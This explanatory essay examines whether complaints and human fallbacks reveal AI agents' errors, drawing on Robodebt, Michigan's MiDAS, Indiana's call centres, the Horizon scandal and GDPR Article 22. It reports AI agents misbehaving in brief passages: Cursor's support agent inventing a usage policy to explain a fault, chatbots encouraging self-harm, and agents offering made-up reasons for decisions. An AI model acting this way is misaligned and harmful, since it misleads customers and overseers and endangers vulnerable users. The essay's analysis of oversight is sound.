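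Who runs the reporting system also matters. An operator knows when it changed the agent and can fix the fault itself, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside organisation can bring in the press or the courts, but it knows little beyond what people tell it and often runs out of money. Sometimes a large customer of the software can run the reporting system well. One hospital system examined its clinicians' comments on an AI tool that writes up appointments and found kinds of error that could affect patients' safety. It did not own the tool, but it could warn its staff and press the developer for a fix.

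Dai and colleagues admit that reports may be too noisy, biased or few to be useful. Some people may file false reports to manipulate the system, and others won't report anything because it is too much trouble or they don't know they can.

### Who complains

The people who complain can be very different from the people a fault harms. This difference is hard to measure, because few reports from a neighbourhood may mean that it has few problems or that its residents don't report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to distinguish these two explanations for residents' reports to city services.

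Researchers have used repeat reports of the same problem to estimate how long problems go unreported. The first report of a fallen tree confirms that the tree is there, and the rate of later reports shows how readily people in the area report such things. Suppose residents report ten fallen trees, the city inspects each one five days after its first report, and 25 further reports arrive during those waits. On average, each tree draws one further report every two days. If people report at a steady rate, the first report also took about two days to arrive after the tree fell.

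Liu and colleagues applied this method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York from 2017 to 2020, accounting for the type of problem, the condition of the tree and the risk it posed. They estimated that residents took an average of 2.2 days to report a typical hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage to roots, sewers or pavements, the averages were 111 and 221 days. Reporting rates differed threefold between some neighbourhoods.

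Reporting was faster in areas with denser populations, higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger share of white residents. The effect of density can be explained by more people walking past each tree, but the other differences remained when the researchers controlled for density. Data from Chicago also showed large differences between areas, though some of the links with residents' characteristics were different.

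Counting reported problems would not have revealed any of this. In New York, areas where people reported quickly had, if anything, slightly fewer reported problems per tree. An operator that compares complaint totals between groups of customers could be misled in the same way.

Complaints about trees differ from complaints about bank accounts, so an operator can't use these results to predict which of its customers will stay silent. The bias can even reverse. Liu and colleagues cite research from India in which marginalised communities tended to use formal channels while dominant groups used informal ones. The same could happen at a company where well-connected customers know an employee to call.

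An operator can't easily use the method, either. It depends on several people independently coming across the same problem, so Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't suit private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat. Irene is the only witness to her frozen account, so if she doesn't get through, there is no second report from which to estimate how long the first one took. To learn which problems go unreported, the company would need an audit sample, a set of cases it checks whether or not anyone complained.

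### Errors that nobody reports

If no customer notices an error, no one will complain about it, even if a person answers every call. New York's tree inspectors told Liu and colleagues that root and sewer problems are particularly hard for residents to find because they are often underground. Those problems had the longest reporting delays in the study.

Decisions about people can be just as opaque. A mortgage applicant knows that the bank turned her down but not that it approved someone with the same income and debts. Dai and colleagues point out that people may not know they were discriminated against until they can compare their treatment with other people's. But their test still depends on such people suspecting enough to file a report.

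Errors in a customer's favour also go unreported. If the agent pays a refund twice, the customer has little reason to complain. An operator that relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about decisions that were too harsh. If it keeps adjusting the agent in response, it could make the agent too lenient without noticing.

Some harms are too private for people to report. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimated that US users had 2.4 million conversations in 2024, and 4 million in 2025, in which they sought support about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it. They based the estimates on usage figures and OpenAI's own data on its models' replies. An international monitor of news reports about AI contained only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, once the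 researchers had removed duplicates and general articles. The estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's. The news cases also involved physical harm or death, which most of the conversations presumably didn't.

### What a rising count means

Complaints can also increase while a system is getting safer. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of incidents conflates how much people use the system, which they call exposure, with how often each use causes harm and how often people report harm. In the complaint formula, exposure is the number of decisions, harm per use is the error rate, and the last three terms together determine how much of the harm the operator hears about.

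Their method estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares the trends. In the self-harm case, harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7, but conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from about 60% to 33%. The researchers class this as "mitigating": more people are exposed, but each exposure does less harm. Allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, they gave this reading a probability of 59%, and gave 10% to the reading that harm per conversation was growing along with use. In the remaining 32%, they could not tell the trends apart.

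The additional 1.6 million harmful conversations are just as serious whether errors or use increased, but knowing the cause helps the operator decide what to do. If the error rate is rising, the operator needs to repair the agent. If only use is rising, the agent is no worse than before, but the operator may need to limit where it uses the agent or improve it faster than its use grows.

Another advantage of comparing two periods is that a constant bias cancels out. If one harmed customer in ten complains in both years, a doubling of complaints still means a doubling of harm. Closing the human fallback removes this advantage, because it changes the share of harmed customers whose complaints get through. The payment company could then correctly calculate a rate of 32 complaints per 100,000 decisions and wrongly conclude that its agent had improved.

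### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists have long debated how far an overseer can rely on complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as centralised, active, direct and costly, and say its methods include reading documents, commissioning studies, making field observations and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and report problems.

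Fire alarms require less work from the overseer, because the people who suffer from a bad decision do the watching. They can also prevent bad decisions, since an agency that expects complaints has a reason to behave. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore argued that Congress could control an agency even while seeming to ignore it.

A human fallback works as a fire alarm, letting customers alert managers to an AI agent's faults. The managers can't read 100,000 decisions a month, but customers like Irene examine their own cases closely, at no cost to the company. Complaints are a weaker deterrent when an AI agent makes the decisions. Managers can still fear complaints, but the agent won't take more care because of them, as an official might. Its behaviour will change only if somebody changes the agent or its instructions.

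People who raise the alarm have an interest in the outcome, and Bawn (1994) notes in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that their reports are not necessarily credible. A thief who has taken over an account, for example, will insist just as the owner would that freezing it was a mistake. Bawn discusses a model by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins in which an overseer has reason to believe a source that gives something up to act, faces a penalty for lying or is known to want what the overseer wants.

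This gives operators a reasonable argument for making complaints a little difficult, since a customer who asks for a person three times probably has a more serious problem than one who asks once. But persistence is a better sign of how much a customer has at stake than of whether she is right. The thief will persist for $9,000 as stubbornly as Irene. Evidence such as Irene's lease is a better test of her story than her persistence, and a person has to look at it.

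Bawn also points out that Congress decides how hard it is to complain, and can make it easier for the groups it wants to help. For an AI agent, the operator decides. Managers who want to find the agent's faults have good reason to make complaining easy. A regulator who wants to find the operator's faults is in a weaker position, because the operator controls how easily users can complain. The regulator needs either its own inspections or a route for complaints outside the operator's control.

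Customers who have no way to complain may leave instead. The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* examines this choice between leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice"). Loyalty can keep dissatisfied customers from leaving and give them a reason to complain. Without it, the customers who care most about quality, who would have complained most effectively, are often the first to leave. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient even though shippers could switch to trucks. Public money protected the railway from the loss of revenue, and the customers most likely to press for better service had left.

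Removing the option to reach a person can set off the same process. Irene would move her business elsewhere as soon as she got her deposit back, and the customers who stayed would be those who noticed fewer errors or had less energy to complain. The company would then receive even fewer complaints per error. Hirschman observed that a business with little competition may be glad to lose its most troublesome customers, since the rest will put up with more.

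## What happened when people could not get errors corrected

Welfare agencies in Australia, Michigan and Indiana changed their systems in ways that made mistakes harder to correct, and their claimants could not go to a competitor instead. Britain's Post Office kept people involved throughout, but its errors went uncorrected for longer than any of the welfare agencies' errors.

None of the four cases involved a language model. Australia and Michigan automated decisions with older software, the Post Office's system kept accounts, and Indiana moved work from local caseworkers to websites and call centres. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how AI agents go wrong, but good evidence of how an organisation can keep making an error while people complain about it.

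### Robodebt

In 2016, Australia's Department of Human Services automated its search for people who had been overpaid benefits, in a scheme the press called Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved, describes the method. Software divided a person's annual income from tax records by the number of fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

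Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims unemployment benefit. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. The software averages her $26,000 over the whole year and so records $1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was out of work. The department demands repayment unless she can show otherwise.

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) is a report on the new scheme by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could require employers to supply missing details. Under the new scheme, the department expected to carry out about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17. It planned to save effort partly by no longer asking employers, so benefit recipients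 had to find their own payslips, some of them six years old.

Until 20 January 2017, the first letter people received left out the helpline number for these debts. They rang the department's general lines instead, where they waited a long time and often reached someone who didn't know how the system worked. Staff had instructions to send callers to the website first, but they were also supposed to refer anyone who was struggling to the helpline. To meet demand, the department hired short-term employees who lacked the necessary expertise, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

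The website led people into debt by asking them to confirm their annual income. A security guard whom Glenn calls Mr S confirmed his because the figure was right. He didn't realise that the software would then spread it evenly over his whole period of employment, and he got a bill for $3,777.43. After he asked for a reassessment and gave more detail, the debt fell to zero.

Another claimant, Ms D, asked online for a reassessment. By her account, she got a text message at two o'clock the next morning saying the department had reviewed the debt and upheld it. The hour suggests that no person had looked at the debt. She took her payslips to an office and asked again, and a specialist cut the debt from $2,203.24 to $332.21.

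Reaching a person did not always help. Ms H left her job in November 2010, and the department's own files showed that it had confirmed this with her employer the following month. Six years later, the software calculated a debt of $5,874.53 as if she had worked there all year. She uploaded bank statements and her contract, but a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked the full year. A debt collector wrote to her, and staff sent her back to the website. The department cancelled the debt in January 2017.

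The department's complaint figures barely reflected these problems. At the end of February 2017, it reported complaints equal to less than 1% of the letters it had sent. Glenn thought the number might be low because staff had resolved many cases by reassessing the debt and had not recorded them as complaints. The department also had no record of one man's call to its complaints line, although Glenn was satisfied that the call took place.

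The Ombudsman's office received 331 complaints about the scheme between November 2016 and March 2017, according to the Senate Finance and Public Administration Legislation Committee's *Answers to Written Questions on Notice* (2017). The department sent debt notices to 126,571 people under the scheme in 2016, so there was roughly one complaint for every 380 people, although the periods don't match exactly.

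Even so, the fault became public quickly. The scheme launched in full in September 2016, and by October the Ombudsman's office was tracking complaints about it separately. In December, a member of parliament publicised the complaints his office had received. On 6 January 2017, the Sydney Morning Herald explained that dividing a year's wages by 26 overstated what people had earned while on benefits if they had received them for only part of the year.

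In November 2016, the department set up a way to flag these complaints as a possible systemic problem. That month, its lawyers advised it to waive a $2,495 debt in full instead of defending it before a tribunal, noting that the case might bring up the averaging process and that defending it would cost far more than the debt. A waiver would give the person who had appealed what they wanted, and the tribunal would have no reason to examine the method.

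Karen Harfield, the manager responsible for the rollout, testified that in January 2017 she had suggested declaring a major incident so the department could check whether its original assumptions still held. She said her superior angrily dismissed the idea.

The outside check also failed. Glenn concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate, based on the information the department had when it calculated them. But he noticed that the department had never worked out how many debts were likely to be too high, and suggested testing a sizeable sample. The department had paused the scheme in January to make improvements, and resumed it after his report.

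The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigators. An earlier royal commission had found that she failed to tell them about 2014 legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. When the investigators did receive the advice, it came with a false explanation that the department had since changed its plans for averaging.

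Robodebt continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised the government, in September 2019, that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. That was more than two and a half years after the newspaper had explained the fault. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and a minister put the number of victims at 433,000. In 2026 the government was still preparing a law to make compensation for about 125,000 people tax-free, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

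The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people be able to deal with the agency online, by telephone and in person, and that anyone affected by an automated decision have a clear way to get it reviewed. It also recommended better ways for front-line staff to report problems, and that agencies be legally required to help the Ombudsman's investigations. A helpline number on the first letter would have met only a small part of these recommendations.

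### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide who qualified for benefits and whether people had committed fraud. The agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old mainframe, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). Michigan Building Trades, a union newspaper, put the cost of MiDAS at $47 million and said one of the system's purposes was to replace jobs.

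FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported that the agency had accused innocent people of fraud and fined them tens of thousands of dollars. In autumn 2015, the agency said its employees would start double-checking the system's findings. For about two years before that, a fraud finding could apparently stand without a routine check by a person.

People also had trouble answering the accusations. State auditors found in 2016 that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people. Someone who receives a fraud notice without clear reasons doesn't know which document would disprove the accusation. Irene, by contrast, can guess that a lease might help because she knows she has just moved and received a large payment.

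A later state audit of the agency's telephone service found that for 244,725 calls, 79% of the total, the agency had no data on whether the caller had reached a self-service queue, hung up or got no answer. Some of those callers may have found what they needed. But the agency could not have used the complaint formula to estimate how many errors it was missing, because it did not know what share of people got through. The agency said it had since replaced the telephone system and that waiting times and abandoned calls had improved dramatically.

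Reporters and auditors brought the false accusations to light, and the agency reviewed its fraud cases under new leaders, finishing in August 2017, almost four years after MiDAS began. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the State of Michigan announced refunds of more than $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings the agency had reversed. A refund returns what the agency took, but it does not make up for whatever people lost while they were without the money.

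### Indiana's call centres

Indiana's case is more about who handled claims than about software. In December 2006, Governor Mitch Daniels signed a contract with a group of companies led by IBM to modernise the state's system for food stamps, health coverage for people on low incomes and cash benefits. The central change, according to Eubanks (2013), was that people would apply online or through call centres with private staff instead of meeting a state caseworker.

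Daniels said the old system suffered from high error rates, fraud, waste and very poor service, and his administration accused caseworkers of colluding with clients. From that point of view, a caseworker's personal knowledge of a claimant was a risk. The plan also had outside approval, since federal agencies had reviewed it for more than two months, according to the State of Indiana (2006).

Claimants could still speak to a person, but usually one in a call centre who had not handled their case before. Sheila Perdue, who had disabilities and needed help with the process, believed she had done her best to provide every document the agency requested. Months later, the agency told her it would end her benefits for "failure to cooperate". The ACLU of Indiana, which represented her, says tens of thousands of people with severe disabilities were told the same thing.

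That wording could also hide errors from the state. If an agency records every incomplete file as a failure to cooperate, its figures don't distinguish a claimant who refused to send a document from one who could not understand the request. Robodebt had a similar flaw. When a person did not respond, even if the letter had gone to an old address, the software applied the averaged income and, at first, automatically added a 10% fee.

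The Nation reported that more than a million Indiana residents had lost benefits or failed to get them by 2009, and that denials had risen by 54% compared with the previous three years. These figures include claimants who did not qualify, so they don't measure wrongful denials, and a recession increases denials because more people apply. IBM blamed economic, political and natural events for the project's difficulties. The Nation still found the rise striking because the federal government had relaxed the rules for food stamps over the same period.

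Daniels took two years to acknowledge that replacing caseworkers with call centres "just didn't work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011). He cancelled IBM's contract in October 2009. One of IBM's subcontractors, which welfare advocates blamed for many of the problems, received a new eight-year contract worth $638 million.

Perdue's lawsuit reached the Indiana Supreme Court in 2012. Case Clips (2012), a digest from the state's courts, says the judges found that she was entitled to reasonable accommodation for her disability but declined to rule that the state must necessarily give her a caseworker. They also held that federal law allows the state to refuse food stamps to an applicant who fails to cooperate. The ACLU says the ruling led the agency to change how it takes in claims.

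### Horizon

Britain's Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches run by subpostmasters. The software was faulty and showed money missing when none was. The Post Office treated the figures as evidence that subpostmasters had stolen the money or falsified their accounts.

Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Each conviction needed a prosecutor and a court, so every case went before people who had the power to decide that the computer was wrong.

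A court that hears one case sees one set of accounts and one defendant with an obvious motive for blaming the software. The same defence from hundreds of people who had never met would have been strong evidence of a fault. Even a well-staffed human channel can miss a systemic error if nobody compares the cases. The Post Office was well placed to compare them because it dealt with subpostmasters all over the country. Its chair, Nigel Railton, admitted in a Post Office (2025) statement that it "did not listen to postmasters".

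Comparing the cases might not have been enough. Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry concluded that the Post Office's bosses maintained the system was accurate when they should have known it was faulty. Hyde (2026) goes further in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, calling the computer evidence "known to be flawed". A pattern in the complaints is useful to managers who don't know about a fault, but if they know and deny it, somebody else has to see the pattern.

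Subpostmasters eventually brought group claims, which allowed a court to consider many people's experiences of the system together. In January 2024, a television drama provoked strong public feeling about the scandal. By then, some subpostmasters had spent more than twenty years trying to clear their names.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published the first volume of its final report, on human impact and compensation, in July 2025. Its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes people who were held responsible for small sums, others who went to prison and some who died before they received compensation. At least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and the inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 had taken their own lives because of what happened to them.

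Counts of the victims differ because they measure different things. BBC News reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were wrongly accused of theft. The Post Office says in *We apologise unreservedly*, its response to the first volume, that more than £1.2 billion has gone to 9,100 people across all the compensation schemes. Most of the people compensated were therefore never convicted, and a count of convictions would miss them.

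Compensation has also been slow. The inquiry criticised the Post Office and the government for an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" towards it. Hyde says legal costs and payments to the litigation's funders took a large part of some settlements.

The rest of the inquiry's report was due in September 2026 at the earliest, and Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* considered even that date very unlikely. More than a decade after the last of those convictions, the police were still waiting for the report before recommending criminal charges against individuals. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) provides a public dashboard of the inquiry's recommendations, updated in October 2026.

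### How far the cases apply to AI agents

Not all of these delays can be blamed on the lack of a human fallback. Robodebt's method was unlawful, and officials had been warned about it in 2014. Better access to staff would have corrected more debts, but the department's lawyers would have learned nothing new from it. The Post Office kept defending its software while subpostmasters disputed the figures. Indiana changed the contractor, the technology and the staff together, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from losing the caseworkers.

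Robodebt can be roughly compared with its own earlier manual stage. From July 2015, before the software was ready, staff applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 mismatches. Everyone who responded spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen to an explanation, judge it and enter the correct figures. Widespread public criticism came only after the automated system launched in full. Glenn thought the project's managers had failed to recognise how much this difference mattered.

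The comparison is imperfect because the earlier group was smaller and the department had picked cases where it thought an overpayment was more likely. But it suggests that the officers probably corrected the debts of many people who could explain themselves, and by doing so may have kept an unlawful method out of public view.

A language model might have served some of these people better than a web form did. Ms H could have explained in her own words that her former employer had changed owners several times, and a capable agent could have searched the department's files for the old confirmation. But without access to those files and permission to cancel the debt, the agent could only have sent her back to the website.

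An AI agent could also make a fault harder to recognise. Robodebt's software applied one formula to everyone, so a journalist could show with simple arithmetic what was wrong. A language model may give two customers different reasons for the same wrongful decision, depending on how each describes the problem. Even if they met, they might not realise they had the same complaint.

### Three hours on Reddit

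The false policy that Cursor's support agent gave customers lasted much less time. In April 2025, some users of the coding tool found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. When one of them wrote to customer support, the agent replied that Cursor was meant for "one device per subscription", according to eWeek.

The user posted about it on Reddit and Hacker News, two forums that many programmers read. dev.ua reports that a Cursor representative replied on Reddit three hours later that no such policy existed. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* records that the false policy reportedly led customers to cancel their subscriptions, but gives no number.

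The users believed the policy and were angry because many of them worked on more than one computer. They were wrong about the cause, but their complaint reached someone who knew the truth. A human fallback can work the same way. Irene doesn't need to know about the address rule, as long as the person who hears from her can look it up.

Several things made the correction fast. Cursor's customers were programmers, who noticed the logouts, could describe them precisely and knew where to report them so that other users would see. The supposed policy appeared in a written reply and applied to everybody, so readers could tell that it affected them. Customers shared a forum that company staff also read. Fortune reported that the news spread rapidly among developers.

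Cursor could also settle the question in one sentence, because it knew whether it had such a policy, whereas a Robodebt recipient had to find payslips from a business that might no longer exist, and somebody then had to recalculate the debt fortnight by fortnight. Cursor's customers could also cancel, and they said publicly why, which gave the company both a reason to act and a description of the problem.

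Correcting the statement did not fix the logouts. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes an apology in which Truell said that the company had changed how it secured users' sessions and was investigating whether this had caused the logouts. Customers had reported a technical fault, and the agent had invented an explanation that presented it as intended behaviour. If they had quietly accepted the policy, the company might have taken longer to look for the fault.

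Public exposure would have helped Ms H less because her problem, like Irene's, was in a single file that strangers could not check. She had the right explanation and needed someone to open that file.

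## The legal right to have a person review an automated decision

European law gives some people a right to the kind of help Ms H needed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since 2018, restricts decisions about people that software makes on its own. Many of the people affected can demand human intervention, which is useful only if the reviewer has the authority, information and time to change the decision. The right applies only when there is a decision to review, so a customer who just has a question must rely on consumer rules instead.

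### Article 22, clause by clause

The first paragraph gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for her or "similarly significantly" affects her. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person, such as whether she will repay a loan.

Lawyers used to disagree about whether a person had to object before this right had any force. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA (case C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice treated the paragraph as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. An operator therefore needs one of three exceptions before it lets software make such a decision:

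- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

An operator that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention from the operator, state her point of view and contest the decision. A second review by an AI agent does not count as human intervention.

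Article 22 has no such list for decisions that a law authorises. That law must protect people's rights, but the article does not expressly require it to provide a human reviewer. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the GDPR, says the safeguards should include human intervention in every case, but recitals are not binding by themselves. This matters most to people dealing with public agencies, whose automated decisions usually rest on a statute. A benefit claimant may have to read that statute to find out whether she can insist on human review.

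The last paragraph adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Software may base a decision on such data only if suitable safeguards are in place and either the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. An AI agent that decides claims for sickness benefit would also have to meet this rule.

### Applying it to the frozen account

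Suppose Irene lives in the EU. The GDPR protects individuals. If she trades under her own name, her address and payments are personal data. But if the account belongs to a limited company, Article 22 may not help her, even if she owns the whole company.

No employee took part in freezing her money, so the decision was solely automated. The freeze also stops her from withdrawing money her contract entitles her to, which is arguably a legal effect. Even if it isn't, a person who cannot pay her rent has a strong case that the effect is similarly significant. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 list decisions about someone's finances, such as eligibility for credit, as an example of decisions with such effects. It would be harder to argue that a ten-minute freeze had such an effect.

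The payment company would probably argue that the freeze was necessary for its contract with Irene. A thief can empty an account in minutes, and no company can have an employee watch every payment. This is a good reason to let software impose a freeze. Keeping the freeze in place after Irene has sent in her lease and the hotel's order is a separate decision, and the need for speed is a much weaker reason to leave that one to software, because by then the money is safe and an employee has time to telephone the hotel.

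If the company relies on the contract, it owes Irene a human reviewer. Because the agent has said it cannot transfer her, the company would then be in breach unless it offers her another way to reach one. The company could instead argue that a law against fraud authorises the freeze, and her rights would then depend more on that law. Either way, the reviewer may look at the lease and keep the account frozen, because Article 22 entitles her to a review and not to a particular result.

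### A refused refund of 40 euros

Suppose a customer receives a cracked lamp and an AI agent refuses to refund the 40 euros he paid. This decision is as automated as the one in Irene's case, but its effects are much smaller.

The customer could argue that the refusal has a legal effect because consumer law gives him a right to a remedy for faulty goods. Few people go to court over a lamp, but the shop could reasonably answer that the refusal doesn't take away that right, since he can still enforce it in court.

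He would then have to show that the refusal affects him as significantly as a legal effect would. Under the 2018 guidelines, this depends on whether the decision could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or exclude or discriminate against someone. For most customers, losing 40 euros does none of these things. Someone with 50 euros left until payday has a better case, but the shop is unlikely to know how little money he has.

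A decision about a small sum can still fall under Article 22. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice had to decide what explanation she was owed, so it did not set a minimum loss. Her case also differs from the lamp buyer's, because the refusal denied her a service and a poor credit assessment can cause trouble with the next company too.

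Article 22 applies to each decision separately. If a faulty agent wrongly refuses 10,000 refunds of 40 euros, customers lose 400,000 euros in total, but perhaps none of them can demand a human reviewer. The threshold spares operators from reviewing every trivial dispute by hand, but it also excludes many of the small, frequent decisions that AI customer service agents make.

Other decisions by the same shop might qualify. If its agent decided that the customer had asked for too many refunds and closed an account through which he sold his own goods, he would lose income, and his position would be much closer to Irene's.

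### When a person is involved in name only

The SCHUFA judgment makes it harder for an operator to avoid Article 22 by adding an employee to the process. SCHUFA had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

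The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low. The Court was worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank, which officially decided, would usually be unable to explain the score, while SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to do so.

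This reasoning could apply to a chain of companies behind an AI agent. If Irene's payment company buys fraud scores from a supplier and freezes almost every account with a high score, the supplier may be making a decision under Article 22. Within a single company, an agent's recommendations could also count as decisions if an employee approves nearly all of them.

The Court did not say how often a person must depart from the software's result for the decision to count as human. Under the 2018 guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who confirms 500 freezes in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, which is too little time to consider a document such as a lease. The number of freezes the employee rejects would also be useful evidence, but the company has that figure and Irene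 doesn't.

Article 22 no longer applies if an employee actually makes the decision, even if they decide badly. If the GDPR had covered Ms H, she would have struggled to demand review by a second person under Article 22, because a compliance officer had already looked at her documents and got it wrong. An operator can therefore comply by having a capable employee make the decision instead of reviewing it afterward. Compliance does not establish whether employees in either role correct many errors.

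### What the operator must explain

Irene can contest the freeze much more effectively if she knows what caused it. If an operator makes decisions covered by Article 22, the GDPR requires it to tell people so and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. People can also request this information after a decision.

Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had assessed the phone customer's credit, resisted explaining its assessment, arguing that its method was a trade secret. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles the company had actually applied, in enough detail to understand which of her data it had used and how. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The company might meet the requirement by telling her how far different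 data would have changed the result.

The Court left some protection for trade secrets. If a company believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This prevents the company from deciding alone what to withhold, but the person may have to start a formal dispute to benefit from it.

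A good explanation for Irene would be short. The company could tell her that its software freezes an account if a payment several times the usual size follows a change of address, and that it would not have frozen hers if she had moved a month earlier. She would then know to send the lease.

The requirement to explain what the company *actually* applied is harder to meet when the company uses an AI agent built on a language model. The agent can always write a plausible reason, as Cursor's support agent did when it invented a policy. A company that simply asks the agent why it froze an account may get a reason that had nothing to do with the freeze.

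The company could get better evidence by rerunning the case with one fact changed. Suppose the agent freezes Irene's account in 18 of 20 runs, but in only 2 of 20 when the company puts her old address back. The company can then tell her with some confidence that the address mattered. The test would have to use the same model, instructions and records as the original decision, so the company would need to have kept them.

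### Making the request when only the agent answers

Irene does not need the agent's permission to use her rights. The GDPR requires the company to make it easy for people to exercise their rights, and it doesn't require requests to take a particular form. A request typed into the chat window may count, since the company tells its customers to contact it there. But a letter or email gives her better proof of what she asked for and when.

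She should identify the freeze, say that she believes software decided it alone, and ask for human intervention under Article 22. In the same message, she can attach the lease and the hotel's order and ask for the logic behind the decision. The company may ask her to prove her identity if it has reasonable doubts, and in her case it will, because it suspects that a thief has taken over the account.

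For a customer who has only reached an AI agent, the best person to write to is often the data protection officer, who advises an organisation on data protection law and monitors whether it complies. Public authorities must have one, and so must companies whose core business involves regular, large-scale monitoring of people, which probably includes a payment company. The organisation must include the officer's contact details in the information it gives people about its use of their data, normally a privacy notice on its website. Data protection officers don't usually decide whether to unfreeze accounts, but anyone may write to them about their rights, and they can pass the request to an employee who does decide.

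The company has one month to tell Irene what it has done about her request. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex or the company has received many, but it must tell her about the delay and the reasons within the first month. If it refuses to act, it must explain why and tell her that she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

These deadlines are too long to help someone whose rent is due on Friday. The right works better for harm that lasts, such as a closed account or an entry on a credit file, than for harm that a person has to prevent within days.

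If the company ignores her, Irene can complain free of charge to the data protection authority where she lives, where she works or where the breach took place. Her dated request will show that she asked for a person and didn't get one.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The Council of the EU's *Comments from MS on Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) presents the Commission's text alongside comments from Germany. The proposal would change Article 22 in two ways.

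The first change would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a rule that a decision may be based solely on automated processing only where one of the three exceptions applies. The second change, to the exception for contracts, would allow a decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

The Commission argues that both changes would provide legal certainty. Under the present wording, it is unclear whether an online lender's use of automated decisions counts as necessary. On the strictest reading it never does, because an employee could assess any loan application by hand, so the lender must depend on each applicant's consent. A looser reading treats automation as necessary if the lender could not otherwise handle so many applications at the price it charges. The proposal would resolve this in the lender's favour, while applicants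 would keep the right to human intervention after the decision.

*Beyond Simplification*, a paper by the European digital rights network EDRi, objects to both changes. It argues that the first turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, which makes automated decisions seem normal. This is the weaker objection, because the same three exceptions would still apply and the words "only where" arguably state the prohibition more clearly than the present text, which the Court had to interpret. The change of emphasis could still influence a court in a doubtful case.

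The objection to the second change is much stronger. EDRi points out that the necessity test would become circular, because a company could design a service around automation and then cite that design as proof that automation is necessary. If Irene's payment company dismissed everyone who used to review freezes, it could then say it had no practical alternative to letting the agent decide.

Germany similarly warned that companies might think they no longer had to consider a human decision as a less intrusive option. Under the Commission's explanatory recital, companies should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective solutions, but the comparison covers only automated ones, so a company could follow that advice without considering whether an employee should decide.

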